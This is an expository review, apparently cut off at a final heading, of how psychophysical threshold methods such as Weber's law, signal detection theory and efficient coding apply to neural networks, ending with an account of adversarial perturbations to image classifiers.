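# How Well Neural Networks Tell Near-Identical Inputs Apart, and How Small a Perturbation Can Be Detected

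## How a discrimination threshold is defined and measured

A discrimination threshold is the smallest difference between two stimuli that an observer can detect reliably. Researchers in psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates measurable properties of stimuli to people's responses, have studied such thresholds since the nineteenth century. Researchers have since applied these methods to neural networks to find out how far apart two inputs must be before a network treats them differently, and how that distance changes as the inputs get larger, brighter or more numerous.

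Studies of how well neural networks detect small changes have produced conflicting results. A change to an image that no person can see sometimes alters a network's output, while a change that any person would notice sometimes does not. Some of the conflict comes from how thresholds are measured. A person's responses to the same stimulus vary from trial to trial, and the classical definition of a threshold depends on that variation. A network's responses usually do not vary, so experimenters have to define its threshold differently, and they have not all chosen the same definition.

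### The difference threshold and the laws built on it

Psychologists call the quantity the difference threshold, or just-noticeable difference (JND). In an example from Simply Psychology's *Just Noticeable Difference (JND) in Psychology*, an observer looks at two lights of 100 units each and turns one up until it is just noticeably brighter. If that happens at 110 units, the difference threshold is 10. Starting from 1,000 units, the same observer would have to reach 1,100. This is Weber's law, after the German psychologist Ernst Heinrich Weber (1795–1878):

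ΔS = kS

Here S is the starting magnitude, ΔS is the difference threshold, and the constant k is the Weber fraction, which is 0.1 for these lights. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (2026), a study of how people read charts, puts human Weber fractions at 0.02 to 0.08 for spatial and colour properties. For judgements of number, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a human range of 0.10 to 0.25. The law also applies beyond raw intensities. *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (Quadri and Rosen, 2021) describes experiments in which it fits how well people tell apart the correlations in two scatterplots.

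*How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes*, a meta-analysis, found that animals roughly follow Weber's law on average, but individual datasets often depart from it in either direction. In a few studies, discrimination got easier at higher magnitudes. Some deviation from a constant ratio is therefore not clear evidence that a network discriminates differently from animals.

The law also breaks down for very weak stimuli. At S = 0 it gives a threshold of zero, as if an observer in total silence could hear any sound however faint. The usual repair is to add a constant:

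ΔS = kS + c

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features*, start from this form to develop their own threshold for networks. With k = 0.1 and c = 2, the constant contributes 2 of the 2.1 threshold at a magnitude of 1, while the ratio contributes 100 of the 102 threshold at a magnitude of 1,000. Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, also add an exponent, making the threshold proportional to (S + d)^γ, so it can grow faster or slower than the magnitude.

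In 1860, Gustav Fechner published an account of how to get from thresholds to a scale of sensation. He assumed that every just-noticeable step adds the same amount to the sensation. If each step is a constant fraction ΔS/S of the stimulus, adding up the steps gives a logarithm. *A Unified Theory of Psychophysical Laws in Auditory Intensity Perception* sets out this derivation for loudness. For the observer with a Weber fraction of 0.1, each step multiplies the light by 1.1, so going from 100 to 200 units takes about seven steps, as does going from 1,000 to 2,000. A pure logarithm goes to minus infinity as S approaches zero. According to *Psychophysical laws as reflection of mental space properties* (2018), the added constant in Weber's law also removes this problem.

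A century later Stanley Smith Stevens rejected this approach. He had people rate intensities directly with numbers, and their ratings followed a power law, M = aS^θ, where M is the rating and a is a scaling constant. The exponent θ depends on the sense, and is about 0.33 for the brightness of a small light and about 3.5 for electric shocks to the fingertips. Doubling the intensity therefore raises the rating by about a quarter for the light and multiplies it by about eleven for the shock. Stevens thought this refuted Fechner's logarithmic law. The two laws are compatible once noise is taken into account, and how they fit together matters for networks, as discussed below.

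### Forced choice and the psychometric function

Measuring a discrimination threshold takes many trials, because near the threshold an observer can get the same comparison right on one trial and wrong on the next. The standard method is the two-alternative forced choice. On each trial the observer gets two stimuli and must pick one, for example the brighter light, so guessing gives 50% correct. The experimenter repeats this for differences of many sizes and plots the share of correct choices against the size of the difference. This curve, called the psychometric function, rises from 50% to 100%. The threshold is usually defined as the difference at which the curve crosses 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

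Some texts put the threshold at 50%, and Simply Psychology uses both figures. The 50% point makes sense when the observer answers "yes" or "no" and the curve runs from 0 to 100%. In a two-way choice, an observer who detects nothing would average 50% by guessing.

To read off the 75% point, experimenters fit a smooth curve to the data. A common choice is the Weibull function, which for a two-way choice takes the form

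P(correct) = ½ + ½(1 − e^(−(Δ/α)^β))

where Δ is the size of the difference, α stretches the curve sideways and β sets how steeply it rises. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) applies this procedure to a network trained to compare the correlations in two charts. The experimenters simulated 100 "participants", each with 400 fresh pairs of images at every base level of correlation, fitted a Weibull function to the network's choices, and took the 75% point as its threshold. They then refitted the data from an earlier experiment on people in the same way, so that both sets of thresholds meant the same thing. The network's thresholds came out close to the human averages.

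Forced choice prevents a bias towards answering "yes", but it is not entirely free of bias, despite its reputation. Michael Landy, a psychologist at New York University, notes in his chapter *Signal Detection Theory* that people often favour the second of two stimuli. Language models can similarly favour the answer labelled A or the one labelled B.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

Many experiments on AI models replace the forced choice with a yes/no question about whether two images differ. The answers then depend both on how well the observer can tell the images apart and on how readily the observer answers "yes".

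Signal detection theory separates the two. In Landy's presentation, each trial gives the observer a single number, the strength of the evidence for a difference. Over many trials this number follows a bell curve with mean μ_N when the pair is identical and a higher mean μ_S when it is not, and both curves have the same standard deviation σ. The observer answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed level, the criterion. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves in units of their noise:

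d′ = (μ_S − μ_N)/σ

An experimenter can estimate sensitivity, d′, from two proportions. The hit rate is the proportion of differing pairs that receive a "yes" answer, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of identical pairs that do. Then d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The criterion, measured upwards from the mean response to identical pairs, is −z(false-alarm rate).

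Landy gives the example of an observer with 47 hits in 60 trials and 21 false alarms in 60, which gives a d′ of 1.17. This is observer A in the table below. The other three observers are invented for comparison.

| Observer | "Yes" to 60 different pairs | "Yes" to 60 identical pairs | d′ | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 47 | 21 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| B | 47 | 47 | 0 | −0.78 |
| C | 47 | 3 | 2.43 | 1.64 |
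| D | 30 | 7 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

A, B and C answer "yes" equally often when there is a difference, but B cannot tell different pairs from identical ones at all, and C is twice as sensitive as A. D has almost the same sensitivity as A but answers "yes" to only half the different pairs, because D requires more evidence before answering "yes". The column for identical pairs is needed to work out both how sensitive each one is and how much evidence each requires.

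People shift their criterion depending on what they expect and how serious the mistakes would be. Airport screeners have reason to flag a suitcase on slight evidence because missing a bomb would be a disaster, but they also have reason to require stronger evidence because bombs are very rare. The wording of a question could plausibly shift a model's criterion in a similar way.

*Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) includes a case where this matters. The researchers showed models pairs of photographs that differed in contrast and asked whether there was a noticeable difference. Three of the models, versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL with 72, 7 and 3 billion parameters, use the same type of image encoder, the component that turns a picture into activations. Over the lowest range of contrast levels, which lay below the human threshold, the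 two larger models never answered "yes" and the smallest did so 75% of the time. The smallest model may be extraordinarily sensitive, or it may be close to observer B. Its "yes" rate rose to 97% at higher contrast levels, so its answers depended at least partly on the images, but only its rate on identical pairs could show how much of the initial 75% was due to sensitivity.

The same difficulty arises in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which measured the faintest striped pattern a model could detect. The study fitted P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β) to the share of "yes" answers at each contrast c, from ten presentations per condition. This function is zero at zero contrast, so fitting it assumes that the model never reports a pattern in a blank image, an assumption that measuring the false-alarm rate would test.

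An unbiased observer with a d′ of 1 in the yes/no task will get about 76% right in a forced choice between the same stimuli, so thresholds set at 75% correct and at d′ = 1 are nearly the same. More generally, the percentage correct in a forced choice equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots hits against false alarms as the criterion moves from strict to lax.

### Assuming noise on a network's representation

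The bell curves of signal detection theory have a width because the internal response to a stimulus varies. A trained network, however, normally computes the same activations each time it receives the same input. A language model may choose its words at random, but only after the network has computed their probabilities. With σ at zero, d′ is infinite for any two inputs that yield different activations, and the threshold is the smallest difference that rounding does not erase. That threshold is correct but not useful, so researchers have instead defined one by assuming noise, by scoring the network's answers, or by finding the change at which its output flips.

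To assume noise, an experimenter takes the network's representation (the pattern of activations at some layer) and treats it as if random variation of a chosen size sat on top. The question becomes how far the input must move before the representation moves further than the noise. Fisher information measures this. If p(r|S) is the probability of response r to a stimulus of magnitude S, then

F(S) = E[(∂ log p(r|S)/∂S)²]

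where E denotes the average over responses. The formula is easier to follow in the simplest case. Suppose the mean response is μ(S) and the noise is a bell curve of fixed width σ. Then log p(r|S) is −(r − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant, and its derivative with respect to S is (r − μ)μ′/σ², where μ′ is the slope of the mean response. Squaring this and averaging over the noise leaves (μ′/σ)². So

√F(S) = |μ′(S)|/σ

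which is the slope of the response divided by the noise. Zhou and colleagues show that d′ between two nearby stimuli is approximately their separation multiplied by this quantity. The threshold is therefore ΔS ≈ d*/√F(S), where d* is whatever value of d′ the experimenter counts as reliable. (For an input that can change in many directions at once, the single number becomes a matrix.)

With d* set to 1, the threshold can grow with magnitude or stay constant, depending on the code. In a logarithmic code, the mean response to magnitude S is the natural logarithm of S, whose slope is 1/S. Fixed noise of 0.02 then gives a threshold of 0.02 × S, which is 2 at a magnitude of 100 and 20 at 1,000. In a linear code, the mean response is S and its slope is 1, so fixed noise of 2 gives a threshold of 2 at both magnitudes.

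| Code | Noise | Threshold at 100 | Threshold at 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic | fixed at 0.02 | 2 | 20 |
| Linear | fixed at 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear | 2% of S | 2 | 20 |

The first row is Fechner's explanation of Weber's law. In the last row, the code is linear but the noise grows with the magnitude, which produces the same thresholds. Zhou and colleagues prove that it is impossible to identify the mechanism from thresholds alone, because any smoothly rising response curve can fit any pattern of thresholds, given the right noise level.

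Zhou and colleagues use this freedom to reconcile Fechner with Stevens. They suppose that ratings reflect the mean response, while thresholds reflect the slope of the mean response divided by the noise. If the mean response follows S^θ and the noise grows in proportion to it, this ratio is proportional to 1/S whatever θ is, so power-law ratings and Weber's law can coexist. Using a noise model taken from recordings of neurons, they also predicted people's ratings from their thresholds for sweetness, saltiness, two kinds of sound and visual contrast. The predictions fitted well, but Zhou and colleagues tuned three parameters to each set of ratings, so the fit is more a test of whether ratings and thresholds are consistent than a forecast of one from the other.

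Human thresholds depend on noise in the nervous system, which extra measurements such as ratings can help to estimate. A deterministic network has no noise of its own, so the experimenter has to assume some. Halving the assumed noise halves every threshold, so the absolute size of a threshold obtained this way is uninformative. How the threshold changes with magnitude is informative only if one accepts the assumption that the noise is the same size everywhere. If the noise is instead assumed to grow with the activations, a linear code can produce Weber's law.

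### Scoring answers to comparison questions

The second approach treats the network as a participant in an experiment. Researchers give it pairs of inputs to compare, count its correct answers and fit a psychometric function. This requires no assumption about internal noise. The resulting threshold reflects every step from input to answer, including the readout, the later computation that turns a representation into a response.

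A deterministic network always gives the same answer to the same pair of images, but it can still have a smooth psychometric function because the stimuli vary. In *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, many different images can show the same difference in correlation, some more misleading than others, and the network gets a fraction of them right. The 100 simulated participants were one network with 100 draws of images. A threshold measured this way partly reflects how varied the images are, so a fair comparison with people needs equally varied images for both.

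Answers also depend on how the question is asked. Cacioli had two language models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, choose the larger of two quantities. On a control task with plain numerals, Mistral scored 50.0% because its choices followed the position of the options rather than the numbers. With the numeral prompts from another part of the same study, both models scored above 97%. Mistral clearly had the information in the second case, so its score in the first is weak evidence that it lacked the information there.

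### Finding the change that flips the output

The third approach uses the network's ordinary task instead of a comparison between inputs. An experimenter alters the input step by step until the output changes. RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer did this with image classifiers in *PsyPhy*. For each class of object, they picked the image that the network scored highest, blurred or rotated it by increasing amounts, and plotted the share of classes that the network still labelled correctly. Because they started from the highest-scoring image, any alteration could only weaken the response or leave it unchanged. They treated the classifier's choice of label as a forced choice with 1,000 options, so guessing yields 0.1% correct and the halfway point between guessing and perfect accuracy is near 50%, not the 75% of a two-option task.

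Zhao and colleagues split a network in two and trained a second, small network to distort the activations passing between the halves as much as possible while keeping the final output nearly the same. Their threshold is therefore the largest harmless change. The smallest harmful change can be far smaller, because only some directions of change are harmless. At matched strength, the trained distortions preserved the network's performance better than random ones did. Anyone who quotes a flip threshold therefore has to specify whether the change was the worst possible one, a random one or the most harmless one.

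This approach can give very different thresholds from assumed noise, as the two codes from the table show. Suppose a network takes in a whole number and outputs only whether it exceeds 500. The smallest increase that flips the output is 2 at 499 and 401 at 100. These figures are the same whether the network stores numbers logarithmically or linearly, because they depend only on the distance to 500. With the logarithmic code and its assumed noise, the threshold at 100 is 2, so a change of 2 is detectable in the representation even though the output stays the same for any increase up to 400.

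A network's activations can also hold a difference that its scored answers do not express. In both of Cacioli's main models, distances between the representations of numbers followed the difference of their logarithms much better than the plain difference, and with fixed noise such spacing implies Weber's law. However, their answers gave Weber fractions of 0.20 for Llama and 0.53 for Mistral. For durations and distances, both models had similar logarithmic spacing but answered at chance. Mixed units may explain part of the chance performance, since the models had to compare things like "1 year" with "200 days".

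### Three views of how networks discriminate

Three views of how well networks discriminate rest mostly on different measurements, so a single network could fit all three. The first is that networks discriminate by ratio, as people do, with thresholds that grow in proportion to magnitude. This view is based largely on representations, and Cacioli's logarithmic spacing is evidence for it. The second is that networks are excessively sensitive and react to changes too small for any person to see. It is based largely on outputs that flip under the worst possible change. RichardWebster and colleagues mention an example of this sensitivity, the noise patterns of Szegedy and colleagues, which cause image classifiers to make unexpected errors. The third is that networks lose differences that are obvious to people. It is based largely on answers to questions, and Chen and colleagues report that leading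 models fall well short of human viewers in simple comparisons of images.

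## The case that networks discriminate by ratio, as people do

Cacioli's finding that language models space numbers logarithmically is one piece of evidence that networks discriminate by ratio. Neuroscientists also developed a general argument to explain thresholds in animals, and it gives a reason to expect the same of networks. A sensory system has limited capacity, and if it uses most of that capacity for the values it encounters most often, its thresholds will be smallest for common values and largest for rare ones. If small magnitudes are more common than large ones, thresholds therefore grow with magnitude, and under one distribution they follow Weber's law exactly.

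### From limited capacity to Weber's law

In the simplest version of the argument, a single neuron's firing rate can take only M distinguishable levels. *Principles of perceptual representation*, a chapter of Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience, explains that the neuron conveys the most information when it uses every level equally often. Its response to a value s must then be proportional to the share of inputs smaller than s (the cumulative distribution). As a result, the response rises steeply across common values and is nearly flat across rare ones.

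Suppose that each value s between 1 and 1,000 occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/s. A third of all inputs then fall between 1 and 10, a third between 10 and 100, and a third between 100 and 1,000. An efficient neuron with 30 levels gives ten to each range, so each level starts about 26% above the one before, whether the values are near 5 or near 500. This is Weber's law with a Weber fraction of about 0.26, and the neuron's response curve is logarithmic, as in Fechner's law. If all values between 1 and 1,000 were equally common, each level would cover about 33 units and the threshold would not depend on magnitude.

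The general rule follows because, under fixed noise, the threshold is the noise divided by the slope of the response. The slope of a cumulative distribution at s is p(s), the frequency of s, so the threshold is proportional to 1/p(s). If p(s) is proportional to 1/s, the threshold is proportional to s.

Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, found this kind of match in the fly's compound eye. The responses of one class of neurons to contrast approximated the cumulative distribution of contrasts in natural scenes. The match is impressive because measurements of the scenes fully determine the predicted curve. However, the curve was S-shaped, not logarithmic, because the contrasts cluster in a narrow range. An efficient code obeys Weber's law only if stimuli occur with the right frequencies in the environment.

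Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, extended the argument to a population of noisy neurons, each of which responds to its own range of values. Their population has N neurons and can afford an average of R spikes. Two functions describe how it spends them: d(s) is the number of neurons per unit of stimulus around s, and g(s) is their peak firing rate. Where neurons are packed more densely, each responds to a narrower range, so the Fisher information is proportional to d(s)²g(s). The aim is to maximise

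∫ p(s) log(d(s)²g(s)) ds

which sets a lower bound on the information transmitted.

The logarithm splits into 2 log d(s) + log g(s), so the two functions can be worked out separately. Adding a neuron near s yields a benefit of 2p(s)/d(s). At the optimum this must be the same everywhere, since otherwise moving a neuron from one place to another would help, and so d(s) = Np(s). For firing rates, common stimuli offer more benefit but also cost more spikes, because the neurons fire more often. The two effects cancel, which leaves g(s) = R for every neuron. The threshold is therefore

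ΔS ∝ 1/√(d(s)²g(s)) = 1/(N√R p(s))

Doubling the number of neurons halves every threshold, as does quadrupling the spikes, but neither alters how the threshold varies with s.

Ganguli and Simoncelli compared these predictions with data on five attributes: the pitch of sounds, the rate at which sounds fluctuate, the orientation of edges, the fineness of visual patterns and the speed of motion. For the first four, they measured how often each value occurs in collections of photographs or recordings, and used this to predict human thresholds accurately, up to an overall scale factor. They had no good measurements of speeds in the environment, so they inferred how often each speed occurs from the thresholds themselves. The speed thresholds therefore do not test the theory.

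None of the five attributes is an intensity such as brightness or loudness, where Weber's law is best known. Neurons that code intensity often respond more strongly as the stimulus grows, instead of peaking at a preferred value. In an earlier paper, *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations* (2012), Ganguli and Simoncelli point out that the entire population is then active at high intensities, so coding them takes far more spikes.

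The same paper shows that the link between frequencies and thresholds depends on what the system optimises. If it maximises information, the threshold varies as 1/p(s). If it minimises the average squared threshold, the threshold varies only as 1/p(s)^¼, because much larger thresholds at rare values would raise the average. The table gives the factor by which the threshold grows when the magnitude grows tenfold.

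| Frequency of value s | Maximising information | Minimising the average squared threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the same for all s | 1 | 1 |
| proportional to 1/s | 10 | 1.8 |
| proportional to 1/s² | 100 | 3.2 |
| proportional to 1/s⁴ | 10,000 | 10 |

Weber's law requires a factor of 10, and each objective produces that factor under only one of these distributions. Ganguli and Simoncelli found in 2016 that maximising information fitted the biological data far better than optimising discrimination. Nobody trains an image classifier to do either, so a network could in principle follow a different rule.

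### Whether gradient descent produces an efficient code

The derivation also requires that neurons or spikes be scarce, and that noise make the scarcity matter. A trained image classifier has no such noise, and its inner layers can contain more units than the image has pixels, so there is little obvious reason for it to use its units sparingly.

Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, found that image-classifying networks are more sensitive to common features. They tested three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two were convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, and the third was a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and exchanges information between them. They showed each network images of stripes and measured how much every layer's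 activations changed when the stripes were tilted slightly. If noise of a fixed size is added to the activations, this measure is the Fisher information. All three networks were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical, the most common orientations in photographs, and people also detect the smallest changes in tilt near these orientations.

Networks with random weights did not show the pattern, and shuffling the trained weights destroyed it. When Benjamin and colleagues retrained networks on photographs rotated by 45°, sensitivity to diagonals rose and sensitivity to horizontals and verticals fell. Some of the original preference survived, and they traced part of it to the rectangular grid on which some networks pool neighbouring pixels. Colour avoids this problem because the grid has no preferred hue. Sensitivity to hue followed the frequency of hues in ImageNet, and when they shifted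 every hue by 90° and retrained a network, its sensitivity shifted to match. These results are good evidence that the training data cause much of the pattern.

Their explanation is that gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, learns common features first. They demonstrated this with a single matrix of weights, W, that learns to reproduce small grey image patches. The perfect solution leaves every patch unchanged and is equally sensitive to everything, so any unevenness must come from the learning process. The patches can be broken down into components that vary by different amounts from patch to patch. The matrix starts out almost insensitive to all of them, and its sensitivity to each grows at a rate proportional to that component's standard deviation. Broad patterns of light and dark vary most, so the matrix learns them early and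 fine detail late. Some of this difference in sensitivity remains after any finite amount of training.

This small model also produced something close to Weber's law. Its threshold for detecting a change in the fineness of a striped pattern was flat up to a certain fineness and then rose in a straight line, as it does in adults. However, the paper gives two different formulas for this threshold, the inverse square root of the sensitivity in a figure caption and the inverse square in the main text, and a straight line under one would be a curve under the other.

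Common features might also be learned first because they are more useful for the task. To separate the two explanations, Benjamin and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network to name the orientation of stripes, and corrupted more of the labels for common orientations until every orientation contributed the same total information. The network still became more sensitive to common orientations. But frequency alone was not enough, since the network did not learn features that carried no information about the labels.

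Gradient descent can therefore favour common inputs even without a limit on capacity, but this does not derive Weber's law. The mathematics covers only linear networks and explains which features are learned first, whereas Weber's law requires thresholds to vary in exact proportion to 1/p(s). In the linear model, the differences in sensitivity would also disappear if training went on forever, so a ratio-like code that arose this way could weaken with further training.

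### Line length in vision networks

A more direct test is to show a network lines of different lengths and measure the distances between their representations. Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, did this as one of 15 comparisons between networks and brains, using a test from a 2021 paper by Jacob and colleagues. For each pair of lines, they measured the distance between the activations in the network's penultimate layer. They then correlated these distances with the relative change in length and with the absolute change, and subtracted the second correlation from the first. They counted a positive score as evidence of Weber's law.

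Among 14 networks trained on ImageNet, positive scores were common in the convolutional networks, but none of the vision transformers had one. One convolutional network, Inception-v3, came extremely close to the human score. Rajesh and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are more sensitive to relative size because they assemble an image gradually from local parts, whereas transformers combine information from the whole image. But they also found positive scores in transformers trained on scenes and on faces, and the scene-trained transformer came closest to the human score of all the networks in that comparison. They overlook this result when they state in their discussion that only convolutional networks show Weber's law.

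The effect of the training images fits the idea that a network's thresholds depend on its training data. It only weakly supports efficient coding, because the study did not measure how often each length occurs in pictures of objects, scenes and faces. Linking the effect to efficient coding would require evidence that short lengths are more common in the scene and face images, by roughly the right amount.

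A positive score also does not establish a constant ratio. For example, a code that stores the fourth root of length gets a positive score on lines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, because the distances between its stored values correlate at 0.96 with relative change (the difference divided by the shorter line) and at 0.90 with absolute change. But with fixed noise, its threshold grows only 5.6-fold when the length grows tenfold, so the Weber fraction falls by almost half. The score shows that a code is compressed, meaning that a given difference changes the stored value less at larger magnitudes, but many compressed codes do not obey Weber's law.

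*MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) states the law in the stricter form, that telling 1 cm from 2 cm should be exactly as easy as telling 2 cm from 4 cm. Its toolbox of images for 30 psychological experiments includes a set for checking this with both line length and intensity. The fourth-root code would fail this check on the same four lines, because its distance from 2 to 4 is 19% greater than its distance from 1 to 2, whereas a logarithmic code would give equal distances.

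Biscione and colleagues also complain more broadly that researchers often infer deep similarities between networks and people from superficial ones. They want "severe" tests, which a false claim would probably fail. The subtraction score is not a severe test, because almost any sufficiently compressed code can pass it. Biscione and colleagues ran 15 networks on nine of their 30 experiments, but they describe these runs as a demonstration, not a strong test of the networks as models of human vision.

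### Numbers of dots

People can tell at a glance which of two clouds has more dots, and their accuracy depends on the ratio between the two counts. In 2019 Nasr and colleagues reported that a convolutional network trained only to recognise objects had developed units tuned to number. Zhang and Wu describe the experiment and dispute its conclusion in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

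Nasr and colleagues showed the network 336 images containing between 1 and 30 items, with seven images for each combination of 16 numbers and three styles. The styles varied features such as the total area of the dots, so that units responding only to those features could be ruled out. A unit counted as number-selective if its response differed significantly between numbers, at the 1% level, but not between styles, and if there was no significant interaction between number and style. Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met this criterion. Each responded most to a preferred number and less to numbers further away, much like neurons recorded in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. More units preferred small numbers than large ones. An efficient code would also devote more units to small numbers if they were more common in the training images.

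Zhang and Wu repeated the analysis with more images. About 2% of units passed with 20 images per combination, and none passed with 80. They also tested an untrained network with random weights, and 12.8% of its units passed on the original number of images. They concluded that the number-selective units were an artefact of testing a huge number of units on too few images.

The result for the untrained network is more damaging, because it removes the reason to think that learning to recognize objects created the units. The disappearance of the units is harder to interpret. If no unit responded to number, about 1% of them, or fewer than 400, should meet the definition by chance, so 3,601 is too many to be ordinary false positives. The definition also becomes stricter as images are added, because a unit must show no significant effect of style. With enough images, even a tiny effect of style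 becomes significant and disqualifies a unit that responds strongly to number. Zhang and Wu's result is therefore compatible with a layer that holds a lot of information about number, mixed with information about appearance. Counting selective units cannot settle whether the layer's thresholds for number follow Weber's law.

Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines*, came closer to measuring thresholds. They gave 40 people and 144 networks the same pairs of dot images and had them choose the image with more dots. The networks first learned to model the images without any information about number, and a linear classifier then learned to make the comparison from their activations. The networks' average Weber fraction fell from 0.32 after one pass through the images to 0.22 after 200 passes, an improvement similar to that of children as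 they grow up.

These figures do not test Weber's law, because the calculation assumes it. Testolin and colleagues modelled each choice as depending on the logarithm of the ratio between the two numbers, and converted the strength of that dependence into a Weber fraction. The same calculation would give a Weber fraction for a network that followed some other rule, but the fit would be worse.

The study is more informative about what else influenced the answers. The size or spacing of the dots affected the networks' answers and those of most of the people. After one pass, the networks' choices followed the total perimeter of the dots more closely than their number. After 200 passes, number had the most influence, though size and spacing still had some effect.

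Such biases matter more when the images change. In the number bisection task, which psychologists have used with pigeons and children, the subject learns to give one response to small numbers and another to large ones, then classifies the numbers in between. In *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks*, Kajić and Nematzadeh (2023) trained networks to label images with 1 or 2 circles "few" and images with 6 or 7 circles "many", then tested them on images with 3, 4 or 5. They used six types of image, each holding different features constant, such as the circles' size or total area.

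The two best architectures were ResNet, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer that merges neighbouring image patches in stages. When the training and test images were of the same type, both often produced S-shaped curves like those of people and animals. Both were also worse at telling larger numbers apart. In 18 of 228 comparisons between pairs of numbers, the rate of "many" answers did not differ significantly, and these were often pairs such as 5 and 6 or 5 and 7.

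A ratio code predicts this result. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 2 and 6 is about 3.5 rather than 4, so 5 lies well within the "many" range. But any compressed code would move the midpoint below 4. The failure to separate 5 from 7 may also be weak evidence about the representation, because "many" is the correct label for both.

The networks did much worse on types of image they had not been trained on. Some gave the same answer for every number. Others reversed the scale, labelling small numbers "many" and large ones "few". The reversal was consistent in networks trained on images with a constant total circumference, where more circles mean less total white area. Kajić and Nematzadeh suspect that these networks had learned to judge area. Training on five types of image and testing on the sixth worked better, but still failed for one type that used outlines instead of filled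 circles.

When area and number vary together, a network that judges area can produce a human-looking curve for number, but the curve then shows how the network discriminates area. The networks had limited training, though, since they started from random weights and saw only 400 images of a single type, or 2,000 when the training covered five types. Kajić and Nematzadeh suggest that pretraining on larger and more varied collections might help.

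### Correlation in scatterplots

The closest match to human thresholds comes from *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, the 2026 study of how people and a model compare correlations in scatterplots. The model is simpler than a deep network. A fixed set of filters, designed to imitate early stages of human vision, reduces each image to about 1,000 statistics, such as how strongly edges of a given orientation and size appear. The only learned part is a linear classifier, which takes the difference between two scatterplots' statistics and predicts which plot has the higher correlation.

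The researchers trained the classifier on pairs in which one plot had a correlation of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 and the other could have any correlation from 0 to 1. Its training labels came from the true correlations and included no human answers. At all six levels, its average threshold fell within or just outside the 95% confidence interval of the human thresholds. At a correlation of 0.4, for example, two plots have to differ by about 0.1 to be told apart reliably.

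Both sets of thresholds fall as the correlation rises. The study calls this consistent with Weber's law, although the law usually says that thresholds rise with magnitude. The study's description makes sense if magnitude means how far a plot is from perfect correlation, which is roughly how spread out the points look. A threshold of 0.1 at a correlation of 0.4 is then a sixth of the remaining 0.6, and the same fraction at a correlation of 0.8 would give a threshold of about 0.03. Many other rules would also produce a steady fall.

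Part of the fall could come from the scatterplots themselves. Each plot had 100 points, and a random sample of that size from a distribution with a correlation of 0.4 typically misses that target by about 0.08, compared with about 0.04 at a correlation of 0.8. If the study labelled its plots by their target correlation, even an observer who read every plot perfectly would have needed differences of about 0.08 at 0.4 and 0.03 at 0.8 to be right 75% of the time. These are close to the values Weber's law would give. The model and people might then have similar thresholds partly because the task sets the same limit for any good observer.

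Efficient coding cannot easily explain the classifier's thresholds, because the training pairs did not favour high correlations; the comparison plots had correlations spaced evenly between 0 and 1. If anything in the model makes high correlations easier to compare, it is more likely the fixed filters, which were not trained on scatterplots.

In *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Relate External Sensory Features to Internal Decisional Evidence*, Green, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small convolutional networks to decide whether striped patches leaned left or right, with tilts drawn evenly from 0 to 60°. In people, sensitivity (d′) rose in proportion to the tilt between 0.4° and 2.4°, but in a second experiment with faint, noisy patches it barely changed between 7° and 42°. The networks reproduced both results. Large tilts were as common as small ones in training, so rarity cannot explain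 why the networks' sensitivity levelled off.

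## The case that networks react to changes too small for people to see

The experiments behind the ratio view changed one property at a time, such as the length of a line or the number of dots. Networks look far more sensitive when an experimenter can alter every pixel separately and use the network itself to choose the alterations. A small change to an input, chosen to make a network answer wrongly, is called an adversarial perturbation. Some are too small for people to see, and these are the main evidence that networks are too sensitive.

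### The discovery of adversarial perturbations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would give an image a wrong label of their choosing. If f is the classifier, x the image and l the wrong label, the task is to find the change r that minimises

‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l

where ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and every value in the altered image has to stay between 0 and 1. This is too hard to solve exactly. They instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error on the label l, and adjusted the weighting until the label flipped.

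"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reports that a barely visible change could make a network misclassify every image tested. For AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, the average change over 64 photographs was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

Random changes of a similar size rarely cause errors. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one small network misclassified every image after changes designed to fool it, which averaged 0.058 in size. Its error rate was 0% with random noise of 0.1 and 5% with noise of 0.3. Some perturbations also fooled networks trained from scratch on different images, so their effect did not depend only on one network's weights.

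Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images lie in "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. Others blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

### The linear account and what remains of it

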